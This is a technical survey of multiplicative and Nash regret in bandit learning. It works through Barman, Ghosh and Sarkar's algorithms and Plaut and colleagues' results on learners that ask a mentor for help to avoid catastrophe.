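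In some applications the wealth is imaginary. Sandoval, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Experimentation*, test whether treatments work by betting an imaginary fortune against the hypothesis that they do not. Each new observation multiplies the fortune by some factor. If the treatment does not work, the expected fortune never rises above its starting value of 1, so the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. Reaching 20 is therefore good evidence that the treatment works. The statistician wants to get there quickly when the treatment does work, so the natural goal is a high growth rate for the logarithm of the fortune. A single observation that multiplied the whole fortune by zero would end the test for good, so the statistician keeps part of it in cash.

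*Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) applies Cover's method with two assets to set prediction intervals that should contain the true value a chosen fraction of the time. The imaginary fortune is again only a mathematical device, and its logarithmic growth bounds how far the actual fraction can be from the chosen one.

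## Choosing one action at a time: bandits judged by the geometric mean

With ten experts, the mixtures in the previous section kept at least a tenth of the best expert's product, because the learner could spread its stake within each round. Here the learner must take one whole action per round, as a doctor must pick one of ten candidate drugs for a patient. It gets only that action's payoff, even if the payoff is zero. It also has only bandit feedback, so it can learn about an action only by taking it. It cannot ask a mentor or abstain.

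Research on this problem mostly assumes random payoffs instead of adversarial ones. Each pull of one of k arms draws an independent reward from that arm's fixed distribution, whose mean is unknown, and the benchmark is the arm with the highest mean, μ*. When rewards add up, exploration sacrifices little reward. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012) explains that, for any given set of arms, a learner can keep its expected shortfall from the best arm logarithmic in the number of rounds, T. On the hardest sets of arms for a given T, every algorithm's total shortfall is at least of order √(kT), or √(k/T) per round.

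When rewards multiply, exploration can ruin the total. Suppose one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0.01. Pulling the worse arm ten times instead of the better one lowers a sum of rewards by 9.9, but multiplies a product of rewards by 10⁻²⁰.

### Nash regret and fairness between rounds

Barman and colleagues began studying products of payoffs out of a concern for fairness. Their main example is a clinical trial that treats a different patient each round. The average benefit can be high even if the first patients get worthless drugs, because the many later patients make up for them. Another common measure counts only the patient in the last round. The geometric mean counts every patient and falls well below the average when some get almost nothing. If 900 patients have an expected benefit of 1 and 100 have 0.01, the average is 0.90 but the geometric mean is 0.63.

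Economists call the geometric mean of people's benefits Nash social welfare. It treats all people alike, and changing the units of one person's benefit does not change which outcome scores highest. It rises when a small amount of benefit moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one, but it can fall if a transfer reduces inequality while losing too much of the benefit. For example, taking 0.5 from someone who has 1 to give 0.1 to someone who has 0.5 lowers the product of their benefits from 0.5 to 0.3.

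Nash regret is μ* minus the geometric mean of the learner's expected rewards. Barman and colleagues give two reasons not to minimize it by running an ordinary bandit algorithm on the logarithms of the rewards. Logarithms are unbounded near zero, and a bound on their sum gives only a multiplicative guarantee for the rewards. The second reason does not apply to a learner whose goal is to maximize the product itself, since a multiplicative guarantee is what it needs.

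### Why the standard algorithm fails

The standard algorithm for random rewards is UCB, short for "upper confidence bound". It gives each arm an index equal to the arm's average reward so far plus a bonus of √(2 log T / n), where n is the number of times it has pulled that arm. Each round, it pulls the arm with the highest index. The bonus is larger for arms it has pulled less often, because their averages are less reliable.

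Barman and colleagues show that UCB's Nash regret can be close to 1. In their example, one arm always gives a reward of 1, and the other has a mean reward of (2e)⁻ᵀ, so small that the arm almost certainly gives 0 every time. While UCB has pulled the bad arm fewer than log T times, the bonus alone keeps that arm's index above √2. The good arm's index falls below √2 as its bonus shrinks, so UCB must return to the bad arm until it has pulled it at least log T times.

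UCB makes no random choices here, so these pulls come in the same rounds on practically every run, and the expected reward in each of those rounds is below e⁻ᵀ. These rounds together reduce the geometric mean to 1/T or less. With T = 1,000, seven of them are enough to reduce it to 0.001.

### The Nash confidence bound algorithm

To avoid this, Barman and colleagues change both the exploration and the index. Their algorithm has two phases:

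1. For the first 16√(kT log T / log k) rounds, pull an arm chosen uniformly at random.
2. After that, give each arm the index μ̂ + 4√(μ̂ log T / n), where μ̂ is its average reward so far, and pull the arm with the highest index.

With ten arms and a million rounds, the first phase takes about 124,000 rounds. In each of these rounds, the learner has a one in ten chance of picking the best arm, so its expected reward is at least μ*/10 however bad the other arms are. At worst, this phase multiplies the geometric mean by 10^(−0.124), or about 0.75. As T grows, the phase takes up a smaller share of the rounds, so this factor approaches 1.

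In the second phase, the bonus depends on the square root of the estimated mean. A reward between 0 and 1 has a variance no larger than its mean, so the average reward of an arm with a low mean converges quickly, and the learner needs less evidence to dismiss it. After 1,000 pulls in a million-round problem, the bonus is about 0.42 for an arm that has averaged 0.81, 0.05 for one that has averaged 0.01, and zero for one whose rewards have all been zero. UCB would give all three arms a bonus of 0.17.

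The proof shows that, with probability at least 1 − 4/T, the best arm's index stays at or above μ* throughout the second phase, so the learner never pulls an arm with a very low mean in that phase. Any arm it does pull then has a mean at most 8√(μ* log T / (n − 1)) below the best mean, where n is the total number of times the learner pulls that arm. Adding up these shortfalls gives a Nash regret of at most 32√(k log k log T / T) + 4/T, provided T is fairly large and μ* is not so small that the bound holds trivially.

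A modified version explores until the rewards of some arm add up to 3,780 log T. This removes the factor √(log k) and gives a bound of order √(k log T / T). If T is unknown, the learner can run the algorithm on windows of doubling length, which multiplies the bound by another factor of log T.

The constants in the explicit regret bound are large. Regret can't exceed 1, and for ten arms the bound is about 0.57 after a million rounds and 0.07 after a hundred million.

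### Why the rate is close to the ordinary one

A geometric mean never exceeds the arithmetic mean of the same numbers, so Nash regret is at least as large as average regret. The lower bound of order √(k/T) therefore also applies to Nash regret, and the best upper bound is larger by only a factor of √(log T), or about 3.7 for a million rounds.

Judging a learner by the geometric mean adds little to its regret because products behave much like sums when no factor is close to zero. A payoff of 0.9 instead of 1 lowers a sum by 0.1 and the logarithm of a product by 0.105. Even at half the best payoff, the logarithmic loss is only 1.4 times the proportional shortfall. Expected rewards can fall much lower only during random exploration, which takes up a vanishing share of the rounds, and even then they are at least μ*/k.

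*Revisiting Social Welfare in Bandits* (Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury, 2025) uses this to return to ordinary UCB. Its algorithm tries all arms equally often, in random order, until the uncertainty about some arm is small compared with its estimated mean. By then every arm's bonus is only a fraction of μ*, so a nearly worthless arm can no longer have the highest index, and UCB is safe to use.

The exploration takes a number of rounds proportional to k log T / μ*². For ten arms with rewards between 0 and 1 and a best mean of 1, that is about 4,400 to 17,700 out of a million rounds. The Nash regret is of order σ√(k log k log T / T), where σ measures the spread of the rewards. The learner has to know σ. Individual rewards may now be negative or unbounded, as long as no arm's mean is negative. In simulations with 50 arms, the algorithm's Nash regret fell faster than that of the Nash confidence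 bound algorithm.

### Multiplying before averaging

As mentioned earlier, Avishek Ghosh's *Nash Social Welfare for Multi Armed Bandits* takes the geometric mean along each run before averaging over runs:

trajectory-wise Nash regret = μ* − E[(product of the pulled arms' means)^(1/T)].

He also studies trajectory-wise regret, the regret of a single run without averaging, and seeks a bound that holds with high probability. This regret is never smaller than Nash regret, because averaging before taking a geometric mean can only raise the result.

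Barman and colleagues had already given this definition in an appendix, but they preferred to judge each patient's prospects before the trial, when nobody knows who will get which drug. They noted that their analysis of the second phase applies to this definition without changes. Ghosh objects that a trial happens only once, so an average over imaginary repetitions does not describe what happens to the actual patients.

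Nash regret can be close to 0 when trajectory-wise regret is 1, even for a learner that finds the best arm almost at once. Suppose one arm has a mean of 1 and the other a mean of 0. A learner tries both in random order in the first two rounds and then stays with the good one. Its expected reward is ½ in each of the first two rounds and 1 in all the others. After 1,000 rounds the geometric mean of these expected rewards is 0.9986, so Nash regret is only 0.0014. But every run includes a pull of the bad arm, so its product is 0 and trajectory-wise regret is 1. If the learner tried the arms in a fixed order, Nash regret would also be 1, although the runs would be no worse. Random order lowers Nash regret because the rewards are averaged over the learner's possible choices in each round before they are multiplied, in effect as if the learner had divided its stake between the arms.

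Random exploration is therefore no help under Ghosh's measure, and his algorithm pulls the arms in rotation instead:

1. Pull every arm once per pass, until the rewards of some arm add up to more than 3,780 L.
2. After that, pull the arm with the highest index μ̂ + 6√(2μ̂L / n).

Here L is log T for the bound on the average over runs, and log(8kT/δ) for the bound that holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The threshold and the form of the index come from Barman and colleagues' modified algorithm.

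Ghosh assumes that every arm's mean is at least some positive number μ_min. Apart from a negligible term, trajectory-wise regret is then at most

C₁√(k log T / T) + C₂ k log T log(1/μ_min) / T,

where C₁ and C₂ are constants. The high-probability bound has the same form with log(kT/δ) in place of log T. Since average regret cannot be smaller than order √(k/T) in general, the stricter measure costs almost nothing in the rate.

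The proof uses the fact that the geometric mean of a run equals μ* × exp(−R̂), where R̂ is the run's multiplicative regret divided by T. The regret of the run is therefore at most μ* × R̂. Each exploratory pull adds at most log(1/μ_min) to the multiplicative regret. In the second phase, with high probability, the learner never pulls an arm whose mean is below μ*/64. The logarithmic loss is then at most 64 times the proportional shortfall, so the usual additive analysis applies.

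These constants are even larger. The proof gives C₁ = 1,536, so for two arms the bound exceeds 1, and is therefore uninformative, until T reaches about 86 million. Ghosh's simulations of 25 arms over up to 10,000 rounds show regret falling toward zero. With the theorem's constants, however, exploration could not have ended within 10,000 rounds, because ending it requires total rewards of about 34,800 from one arm. The simulated algorithm must have used smaller constants, so its good performance is not direct evidence about the algorithm in the theorem.

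Ghosh's measure still multiplies the arms' means, not the rewards. Barman and colleagues call a measure based on realized rewards unreasonable, because even the best arm may sometimes yield 0. An arm that yields 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise has a mean of 0.9, but 1,000 pulls of it will almost certainly include a zero, which makes the product of the rewards 0. If a reward of 1 stands for surviving the round, the mean is the right factor to multiply, but a learner that estimates it from a mixture of ones and zeros has to keep learning after a round it did not survive.

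### When an arm may be worth nothing

Ghosh's assumption of a positive lower bound is unavoidable. He proves that if the best arm has a mean of 1 and another has a mean of 0, trajectory-wise regret is at least the probability that the learner ever pulls the arm with mean 0. The product is 0 on any run where the learner pulls that arm, so the average geometric mean is at most the probability that the learner never pulls it.

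A learner cannot rule out ruin by avoiding suspicious arms, because it has no evidence about any arm before its first pull. Suppose that one of k arms has a mean of 1, the others have a mean of 0, and the learner does not know which is which. Any rule for the first pull picks some arm with probability at most 1/k. If that arm is the good one, the learner is ruined in the first round with probability at least 1 − 1/k. Its trajectory-wise regret is therefore at least 1 − 1/k, no matter how many rounds T it plays.

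Sawarni, Pal and Barman (2023), in *Nash Regret Guarantees for Linear Bandits*, had already pointed out that one pull of a zero-reward arm makes the geometric mean of realized rewards zero, and that every arm needs at least one pull. Nash regret hides this problem because it uses each round's expected reward, which averages over many runs. If the zero is equally likely to come in any of T rounds, it lowers each round's expected reward by only about 1/T.

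The floor makes the loss from each exploratory pull finite. The learner doesn't need to know the floor. The bound depends on it only through log(1/μ_min), which grows slowly as the floor falls, and Ghosh concludes that the floor has only a minor effect on regret.

That is true of the geometric mean but not of the product. Suppose a learner has a million rounds and two arms with means of 1 and 0.01. With Ghosh's constants, it explores until it has pulled each arm about 52,000 times. The pulls of the worse arm alone multiply the geometric mean by about 0.79, a noticeable but bearable loss that fades as the number of rounds T grows, but they multiply the product by about 10^(−104,000).

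### Linear rewards and other means

In a linear bandit, d numbers describe each arm, and its mean reward is a weighted sum of them with unknown weights. Every pull then gives information about all the arms, so a learner can handle infinitely many. But picking arms uniformly at random no longer ensures a decent expected reward, because nearly all of them may give little or no reward.

To solve this, Sawarni and colleagues take the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the convex hull of the arms and pick at random from at most d + 1 arms whose weighted average is the ellipsoid's center. This guarantees an expected reward of at least μ*/(d + 1), however many arms there are. Half of the exploratory pulls follow this rule, and the rest go to the arms that are most informative about the reward model's weights.

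With infinitely many arms, Sawarni and colleagues obtained a Nash regret of order d^(5/4) log T / √T. In *Improved Algorithms for Nash Welfare in Linear Bandits*, Sarkar, Pandey and Chowdhury (2026) improved this to d log T / √T, which matches the lower bound except for logarithmic factors. As in their work on separate arms, they use the data to decide when to stop exploring and then switch to a standard algorithm.

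The geometric mean also belongs to a larger family, the p-means. The p-mean of T numbers is the 1/p-th power of the average of their p-th powers. It is the ordinary average for p = 1, approaches the geometric mean as p goes to 0, and approaches the smallest number as p goes to minus infinity. Lower values of p therefore give more weight to the smallest numbers. *p-Mean Regret for Stochastic Bandits* (Krishna, John and colleagues, 2024) introduced the corresponding regret, which compares μ* with the p-mean of the expected rewards.

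The table gives the main rates without constants and logarithmic factors. For negative p, q stands for −p.

| Range of p | k arms, 2024 | k arms, 2025 | Linear rewards, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | √(k/T) | √(k/T) | d/√T |
| −1 to 0 | k^(3/4) / T^(1/4) | k^((1+q)/2) / √T | d^(1+q/2) / √T |
| Below −1 | √k / T^(1/(4q)) | q k^((1+q)/2) / √T | q d^(1+q/2) / √T |

The rates from 2024 also require every arm's mean to exceed a threshold that shrinks as T grows. For two arms and a million rounds, the threshold is above 1, so no arm with rewards between 0 and 1 can meet it. Krishna and colleagues call the assumption mild because in the limit it only requires positive means. Sarkar and colleagues reply that by the same reasoning a regret of T^(−1/4) would be as good as T^(−1/2), since both go to zero. Their own bounds require only that no mean be negative.

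Stricter fairness takes much longer to achieve. For ten arms and p = −5, the 2025 rate does not fall below 1 until T passes 25 million, even ignoring constants and logarithms. Nobody has yet proved that it must take this long. In the limit, where only the worst-off person counts, success is impossible because the first patient arrives before the learner knows anything. If only one of the k arms is any good, that patient's expected reward may be no more than μ*/k.

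### From the geometric mean back to the product

Nash regret can approach zero while the product of expected rewards falls far below the benchmark's. With two arms and a million rounds, √(k log T / T) is about 0.005. Suppose an algorithm achieved exactly this regret, which is far lower than the proved constants guarantee, on a problem where the best mean is 1. The geometric mean of its expected rewards would be 0.995. Their product would be 0.995^1,000,000, or roughly exp(−5,000), which is a decimal point followed by more than 2,000 zeros, compared with 1 for the benchmark.

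More rounds make this worse. After a hundred million rounds the regret falls to about 0.0006, but the product falls to roughly exp(−60,000). To keep 99% of the benchmark's product over a million rounds, the learner can fall short by only about 10⁻⁸ per round.

A better algorithm could not close this gap. When no mean exceeds 1, the logarithmic loss from pulling an arm is at least as large as the additive loss, so expected multiplicative regret is at least as large as total additive regret. On the hardest sets of arms, total additive regret is of order √(kT), which grows without limit, so no bandit algorithm can guarantee subconstant regret. Ghosh lists a logarithmic bound for fixed arms as an open problem, but even if total multiplicative regret were only log T on an easy set of arms, the learner would end with just 1/T of the benchmark's product.

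If the means are chances of survival, a bound on Nash regret alone does not guarantee the learner any chance of surviving. The learner that tried both arms in random order had a Nash regret of 0.0014 and no chance of surviving. Ghosh's measure does give a guarantee, because a trajectory-wise regret of r implies an expected product of at least (μ* − r)ᵀ. With r = 0.005 and a million rounds, this lower bound on the chance of survival is again about exp(−5,000).

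## Payoffs as survival probabilities, and why rare questions are not enough

A bandit learner can find out about an arm only by pulling it, so no algorithm helps if the first pull is fatal. Plaut and colleagues study a learner that can also ask a mentor, as a junior doctor might ask a senior one. They prove that unless something limits the policies the mentor might have, a learner whose questions become rare can be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

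### The model

Each of the T rounds begins with an input, a list of numbers such as the measurements of a spot on an X-ray. The learner then either picks one of finitely many actions or queries the mentor, who has a fixed policy that assigns an action to every input. When it queries, the learner sees the mentor's action for the current input, takes it and receives its payoff. Querying is therefore exactly as safe as following the mentor's policy, which need not be perfect. Plaut and colleagues' examples of a mentor include a human doctor who supervises AI doctors and a driver who can take over a robotic vehicle in an emergency.

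An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in the current round, given that none has happened before. An adversary chooses the inputs and payoffs and can adapt both to what the learner has done so far.

In this model, the learner never sees any payoffs, including its own, so everything it knows about safety comes from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues argue that in real life people find out whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, although they may notice some close calls. A learner that is still playing has seen only rounds that went well, which are weak evidence of safety. To notice a one-in-100,000 risk from experience, it would have to take the risky action about 100,000 times, and it would have a 37% chance of surviving them all.

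By the chain rule, the product of the learner's payoffs is its overall chance of avoiding catastrophe, even when the rounds are not independent. For example, suppose two trucks cross a bridge that has a 10% chance of being weak. A sound bridge always holds, and a weak one holds with probability ½ at each crossing. The first crossing is safe with probability 0.95. If the bridge holds, it is more likely to be sound, so the payoff of the second crossing rises to about 0.974. The product is 0.925, which equals the 0.9 chance that the bridge is sound plus the 0.1 × ¼ chance that it is weak but holds twice. Treating the crossings as independent would give 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90, which is too low.

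### The two goals

Plaut and colleagues want the learner's total regret against the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks for help to both go to zero as T grows. These goals, subconstant regret and a sublinear number of queries, must hold in the worst case over all payoffs and mentors that the assumptions allow. Either goal alone is trivial, because a learner can avoid all regret by always asking or avoid all queries by never asking.

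A sublinear number of queries can still be large. For example, T^0.9 queries over a million rounds is about 251,000, or roughly one every four rounds.

Subconstant regret goes to zero as a function of the horizon T, not of the current round, as Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) explain in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, a follow-up about environments where actions change future states. During a run, regret never shrinks if the mentor does at least as well as the learner in every round. A learner with more rounds ahead therefore has to be more careful from the start. If total regret is to be 1/√T, for instance, regret per round must average about 3 × 10⁻⁵ when T is 1,000, but only 10⁻⁹ when T is a million.

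### Local generalization

The same input rarely comes up twice, so an answer from the mentor is of little use unless it also tells the learner something about other inputs. Much of the earlier work on asking for help used Bayesian inference, in which the learner starts with probabilities for all the ways the world might be and updates them as it goes. In complex environments this can take far too much computation. Plaut and colleagues assume local generalization instead. Let π(x) be the mentor's action for input x, and μ(x, y) the payoff of action y for that input. The assumption is that some number L exists such that, for any two inputs x and x′ and in every round,

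|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L × (distance between x and x′).

The first payoff is what the learner would get by doing what the mentor would do now. The second is what it would get by copying what the mentor did for x′. If the mentor ignored a 3 mm spot on an X-ray, ignoring a 3.1 mm spot of the same density in the same place is probably safe too. With L = 0.01 per millimeter, copying the mentor would lower the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001. For a 9 mm spot, copying could lower it by up to 0.06, so the learner should ask again.

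The assumption fails if the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm and the input records only the size of the spot. Plaut and colleagues reply that the two spots are then not really similar, and that a better encoding would place them far apart. The learner does not need this encoding or the value of L, but it does need to measure how far a new input is from earlier ones. That is still a demanding requirement, because people may not know beforehand that the risk jumps. Many methods detect unfamiliar inputs, but Plaut and colleagues leave open whether those methods measure distance in a way that satisfies the assumption.

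A more familiar condition, Lipschitz continuity, also implies local generalization if the mentor always picks the best action. Suppose no action's payoff changes by more than L per unit of distance. At x′, the mentor's action is at least as good as any other. Moving from x′ to x lowers that action's payoff by at most L times the distance and raises any other action's payoff by at most the same amount. Copying the mentor's action from x′ at x therefore gives a payoff at most 2L times the distance below the best possible at x.

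### Difference of products, difference of logarithms

Let M be the product of the mentor's payoffs and P the product of the learner's. One possible measure of regret is M − P, the amount by which the learner's chance of survival falls short. Plaut and colleagues use R = log M − log P, the multiplicative regret of the earlier sections. Since P = M × exp(−R),

M − P = M × (1 − exp(−R)).

M is a probability, so it is at most 1, and for positive R the factor in brackets is at most R. So if R goes to zero, M − P does too. But M − P can go to zero without R doing so when the mentor's own chance of survival goes to zero, as in the first section's example, so the logarithmic measure is stricter.

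The two measures nearly agree when the mentor is almost perfectly safe. With M = 1 and P = 0.98, they are 0.02 and 0.0202.

The logarithmic measure requires a positive floor on the mentor's payoff, because if the mentor and the learner both received zero, the regret would be infinity minus infinity. The learner's payoff doesn't need a floor. In the follow-up paper, when Plaut and colleagues use multiplicative regret, they make the stronger assumption that every possible payoff has a positive floor.

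A mentor can still be unsafe even if it has a floor that makes the regret well defined. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes applications should have a mentor whose floor is close to 1, and that applications without such a mentor should perhaps be avoided. Over a million rounds, the floor has to be very close to 1, since a mentor survives with probability 99% only if its average risk is about one in a hundred million per round.

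### How the additive and multiplicative measures are related

In the follow-up, Plaut and colleagues interpret additive regret as the total irreversible damage rather than the probability of a single catastrophe. A short lemma connects additive regret to multiplicative regret.

Let m be the mentor's payoff in some round and p the learner's, with m ≥ p > 0. Any positive number a satisfies 1 − 1/a ≤ log a ≤ a − 1. Setting a = m/p gives

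(m − p)/m ≤ log(m/p) ≤ (m − p)/p.

The middle term is what this round adds to the multiplicative regret, while m − p is what it adds to the additive regret. Since m is at most 1, the left side is at least m − p. The right side is at most (m − p)/p_min, where p_min is the learner's smallest payoff in the whole run. Adding up all the rounds gives

additive regret ≤ multiplicative regret ≤ additive regret / p_min.

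If the learner's payoff is ever zero, the multiplicative regret is infinite and the first inequality still holds.

The two learners in the first section's thousand-round example both had an additive regret of 1. For the learner that always received 0.999, the lemma bounds the multiplicative regret between 1 and 1.001. For the learner that received a single 0, p_min is 0, so the lemma gives no upper limit, and the multiplicative regret is indeed infinite.

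Both inequalities require the mentor to do at least as well as the learner in every round. Plaut and colleagues state this condition only for the first, but the second can fail without it. Suppose the mentor's payoffs in two rounds are 0.2 and 0.9, and the learner's are 0.1 and 1. The sums are equal, so additive regret is zero, but the products are 0.18 and 0.1, so multiplicative regret is 0.59. This omission does not affect their guarantees for the learner, because their proofs bound the learner's shortfall in each round and do not rely on rounds where it beats the mentor.

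It makes little difference whether a learner with this goal adds or multiplies its payoffs, as long as they stay well above zero. If every payoff is at least 0.9, the two regrets are within about 11% of each other, and one goes to zero exactly when the other does.

### A world that defeats rare questions

Plaut and colleagues prove their impossibility theorem with a very plain environment. The inputs are independent random points between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and there are two actions, 0 and 1. The payoffs are the same in every round. The adversary sets them up as follows:

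1. Cut the interval from 0 to 1 into f sections of equal width.
2. For each section, flip a fair coin to decide which action is correct there.
3. Let the correct action pay 1.
4. Let the wrong action pay 1 minus L times the distance from the input to the nearest edge of its section.

The mentor always takes the correct action, so it never causes a catastrophe. The wrong action's payoff is almost 1 near the edges of a section and falls to its lowest value, 1 − L/(2f), in the middle. Its average payoff is 1 − L/(4f).

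These errors cause the largest losses that local generalization allows here. If the mentor's action at another input is wrong for the current one, the other input must lie in a different section, so it is at least as far away as the nearest edge. Local generalization limits the loss to L times the distance between the two inputs. Both actions have a payoff of 1 at the edges, so the adversary can also set each section's coin independently of the neighboring sections.

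A query reveals the coin of one section and nothing about any other. If the learner makes at most Q queries and f is much larger than Q, it has to guess in most sections, and it is wrong about half the time. In T rounds it makes about T/2 errors with an average loss of L/(4f), so its regret is roughly

T/2 × L/(4f) = LT/(8f).

Plaut and colleagues set f to about √(QT), which lies between Q and T. When Q is sublinear, Q becomes a vanishing fraction of f, so nearly all sections remain unqueried. At the same time f becomes a vanishing fraction of T, so LT/(8f) grows without limit. Substituting √(QT) for f gives a regret of about (L/8) × √(T/Q). The theorem states that the worst-case expected regret of any algorithm is at least of order

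L × √(T/(Q + 1)),

where Q is now the largest expected number of queries the algorithm makes in any environment, and adding 1 covers learners that never ask. The bound applies to additive as well as multiplicative regret.

For example, with L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, there are about 31,600 sections, and each receives about 32 inputs. The learner can query only about 3% of the sections. The mentor is certain to survive, but the learner's regret is about 1,000,000/(8 × 31,600), or 4, so it has about a 2% chance of surviving.

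No payoff in this example is below 0.99998. About half a million errors together ruin the learner, but each lowers its chance of surviving that round by less than 2 in 100,000, so a designer who tested decisions one at a time would find each one acceptable.

### From the estimate to the proof

The estimate treats averages as certain, and the learner might place its queries cleverly. To handle both problems, Plaut and colleagues count only inputs in the middle half of a section, where a wrong action lowers the payoff by at least L/(4f). At least f − Q sections never receive a query. In each of these, the action the learner took more often on the counted inputs is wrong with probability ½, because the learner has no information about the section's coin. Very probably, the more frequent action is wrong in at least a quarter of the unqueried sections, and in those the learner errs on at least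 half of the counted inputs.

If the average regret over all sequences of coin flips is high, at least one sequence has regret at least that high, which is enough for a worst-case bound. The argument so far concerns additive regret. Because the mentor does at least as well as the learner in every round, the lemma implies that the multiplicative regret is at least as large.

These simplifications replace the constant 1/8 with 1/256, so for the example the proof guarantees a regret of only about 0.12 instead of 4. The estimate of 4 is more realistic, because the smaller constant comes from simplifying the proof and not from anything a learner could exploit.

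The corollary about survival follows because the mentor's product is 1, so the learner's product is exp(−R), which goes to zero as its regret R grows. For any algorithm that makes a sublinear number of queries, the worst-case chance of survival therefore goes to zero as T goes to infinity, even though the mentor is perfect. A learner that makes √T queries has an estimated chance of 2% for a million rounds, about 4 × 10⁻⁶ for a hundred million and 7 × 10⁻¹⁸ for ten billion.

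The worst case changes with T, since a longer run requires more and narrower sections. The theorem therefore does not describe a single world in which every learner is eventually ruined. If the number of sections is fixed, a learner whose queries keep increasing could eventually ask about all of them. But a learner that must commit to a querying schedule without knowing how finely the world is divided has no guarantee.

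### Too few sections, or too many

The number of sections has two opposite effects. Narrower sections make each wrong guess cheaper, because the wrong action has less room to get worse before the next edge. Wider sections make errors more expensive, but the learner can then ask about a larger share of them. Allowing for the queried sections, the estimate of the regret becomes (1 − Q/f) × LT/(8f). With L = 1, a million rounds and 1,000 queries, this gives:

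| Sections | Average loss from a wrong guess | Estimated regret | Estimated chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.00025 | 0 | 100% |
| 2,000 | 0.000125 | 31 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 31,600 | 0.000008 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000025 | 0.12 | 88% |

With 1,000 sections, the learner asks once in each and makes no errors. With a million sections, it is still wrong half the time, but its total loss stays near L/8 no matter how long the run is. Plaut and colleagues use this case to explain why f must grow more slowly than T.

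The estimated regret is largest with 2Q sections, not √(QT). Half of the sections then never receive a query, and the estimate is LT/(32Q). This grows in proportion to T/Q rather than √(T/Q), so the theorem's lower bound is weaker than the construction allows. The bound is still strong enough for the corollary, which requires only that regret grow without limit.

When inputs lie between 0 and 1, no environment can force the total loss to grow faster than T/Q. A learner can divide the interval into Q equal cells, ask the first time an input lands in each cell, and reuse that answer for later inputs in the same cell. By local generalization, it loses at most L/Q per round, or LT/Q in total. To keep the total loss below a fixed amount in the worst case, the learner must make a number of queries proportional to T.

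The result also depends on the payoffs being hidden. If the learner saw the exact payoff of each action it took, any payoff below 1 would reveal an error, so the learner would make at most one error per section. With 31,600 sections and no queries, its expected loss would be about 0.12, and its survival probability would be about 88% instead of 2%.

### What kind of mentor the construction needs

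The mentor's policy in this environment can be any assignment of the two actions to the f sections. If we choose one input from each section, then for every possible combination of answers, the class contains a policy that produces it. No larger set of inputs has this property, because it would include two inputs from the same section, which always get the same answer. The class therefore has VC dimension f, which is about 31,600 in the example with 1,000 queries. Since f grows without bound as T grows, the classes taken together have infinite VC dimension, and hence infinite Littlestone dimension.

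A mentor with a simpler policy would be much easier to learn from. Suppose its policy is a threshold, with "yes" below some cutoff and "no" above it. One "yes" then settles the answer for every smaller input, so the adversary cannot set the sections independently, and a few well-placed questions narrow the cutoff to a tiny interval. The next section describes an algorithm by Plaut and colleagues that achieves both goals when the policy class has finite VC dimension and the inputs are smooth, or when the class has finite Littlestone dimension.

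But a simple policy class is not enough on its own. Plaut and colleagues prove this with a mentor that takes action 1 inside a single interval and action 0 everywhere else. The class of such policies has VC dimension 2, and the inputs are again uniformly random, so a learner that could tolerate mistakes would learn the mentor's policy easily. The payoff is 1 for matching the mentor and 0 otherwise. Local generalization then fails for every L, because two inputs on opposite sides of the interval's edge can be arbitrarily close, and copying the answer from one to the other reduces the payoff from 1 to 0.

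The adversary divides the inputs into f sections as before and picks one at random as the mentor's interval. With 31,600 sections and 1,000 queries, the learner has at most about a 3% chance of finding that interval. If it doesn't find it, it can answer 0 everywhere else, which is fatal as soon as one of the 32 or so inputs in the hidden section arrives. It can also try action 1 somewhere, but it will almost certainly choose the wrong place, which is equally fatal. Its chance of ruin is about 97%, and for any sublinear number of queries goes to 1 as T grows. If local generalization held with L = 1, a learner that answered 0 every time would make the same 32 or so errors, but together they would lower its chance of survival by only about 0.00025.

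## Learning from a mentor: the algorithm and its guarantee

A learner that cannot ask its mentor about everything can still stay safe if it makes few mistakes and each one does little damage. A simple enough policy class keeps mistakes rare, and local generalization limits the damage from each. The previous section showed that a learner with only one of these can be ruined. Plaut and colleagues prove that with both, the learner's total regret and the share of rounds in which it asks for help go to zero as the number of rounds, T, grows.

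Their algorithm does the following in each round:

1. Let a standard learning method called Hedge propose an action.
2. With a fixed probability p, query the mentor whatever the input is, and use the answer to improve later proposals.
3. Find the nearest stored example for which the mentor chose the proposed action. If it is farther away than a fixed limit, query the mentor and store the input with the answer.
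4. If there was no query in this round, take the proposed action.

One parameter, ε, sets both the probability and the distance limit. The probability p is 1/√(εT), and the limit is ε^(1/n), where n is the number of measurements in each input. As a running example, suppose inputs are single numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the mentor answers "yes" below some cutoff and "no" above it. With a million rounds and ε = 0.0001, the learner asks at random in a tenth of the rounds, and the distance limit is 0.0001.

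### Replacing the policy class with a finite list

Hedge needs a finite list of policies, but there are infinitely many possible cutoffs. The learner therefore works with a cover, a finite list that contains a good substitute for every policy in the class.

When inputs are smooth, the substitute may differ slightly from the original. For every policy in the class, the list must contain one that disagrees with it on at most a fraction ε of uniformly distributed inputs. In the example, 5,000 cutoffs spaced 0.0002 apart are enough, because every possible cutoff is within 0.0001 of one of them. The best policy on the list then disagrees with the mentor in at most about 100 of the million rounds. If the inputs are only σ-smooth, the number of disagreements can be up to 1/σ times as large. A class of VC dimension d always has a cover of at most (41/ε)^d policies. This bound can be far larger than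 necessary, and in the example it is 410,000.

An adversary who fully controls the inputs could place them all between the mentor's cutoff and the nearest cutoff on the list. The cover must therefore contain, for every sequence of inputs, a policy that matches the mentor exactly on that sequence. The textbook by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David shows how to build such a cover for a class of Littlestone dimension d. The construction starts from a learner that makes at most d mistakes whenever some policy in the class is always right. Each member of the cover is a copy of this learner that reverses its answer in up to d rounds, fixed in advance, and treats the resulting answers as correct. Whatever the mentor's policy, one copy reverses exactly the answers that would have been wrong. For T rounds, there are at most (eT/d)^d copies, or about 2.7 million when d = 1 and T is a million.

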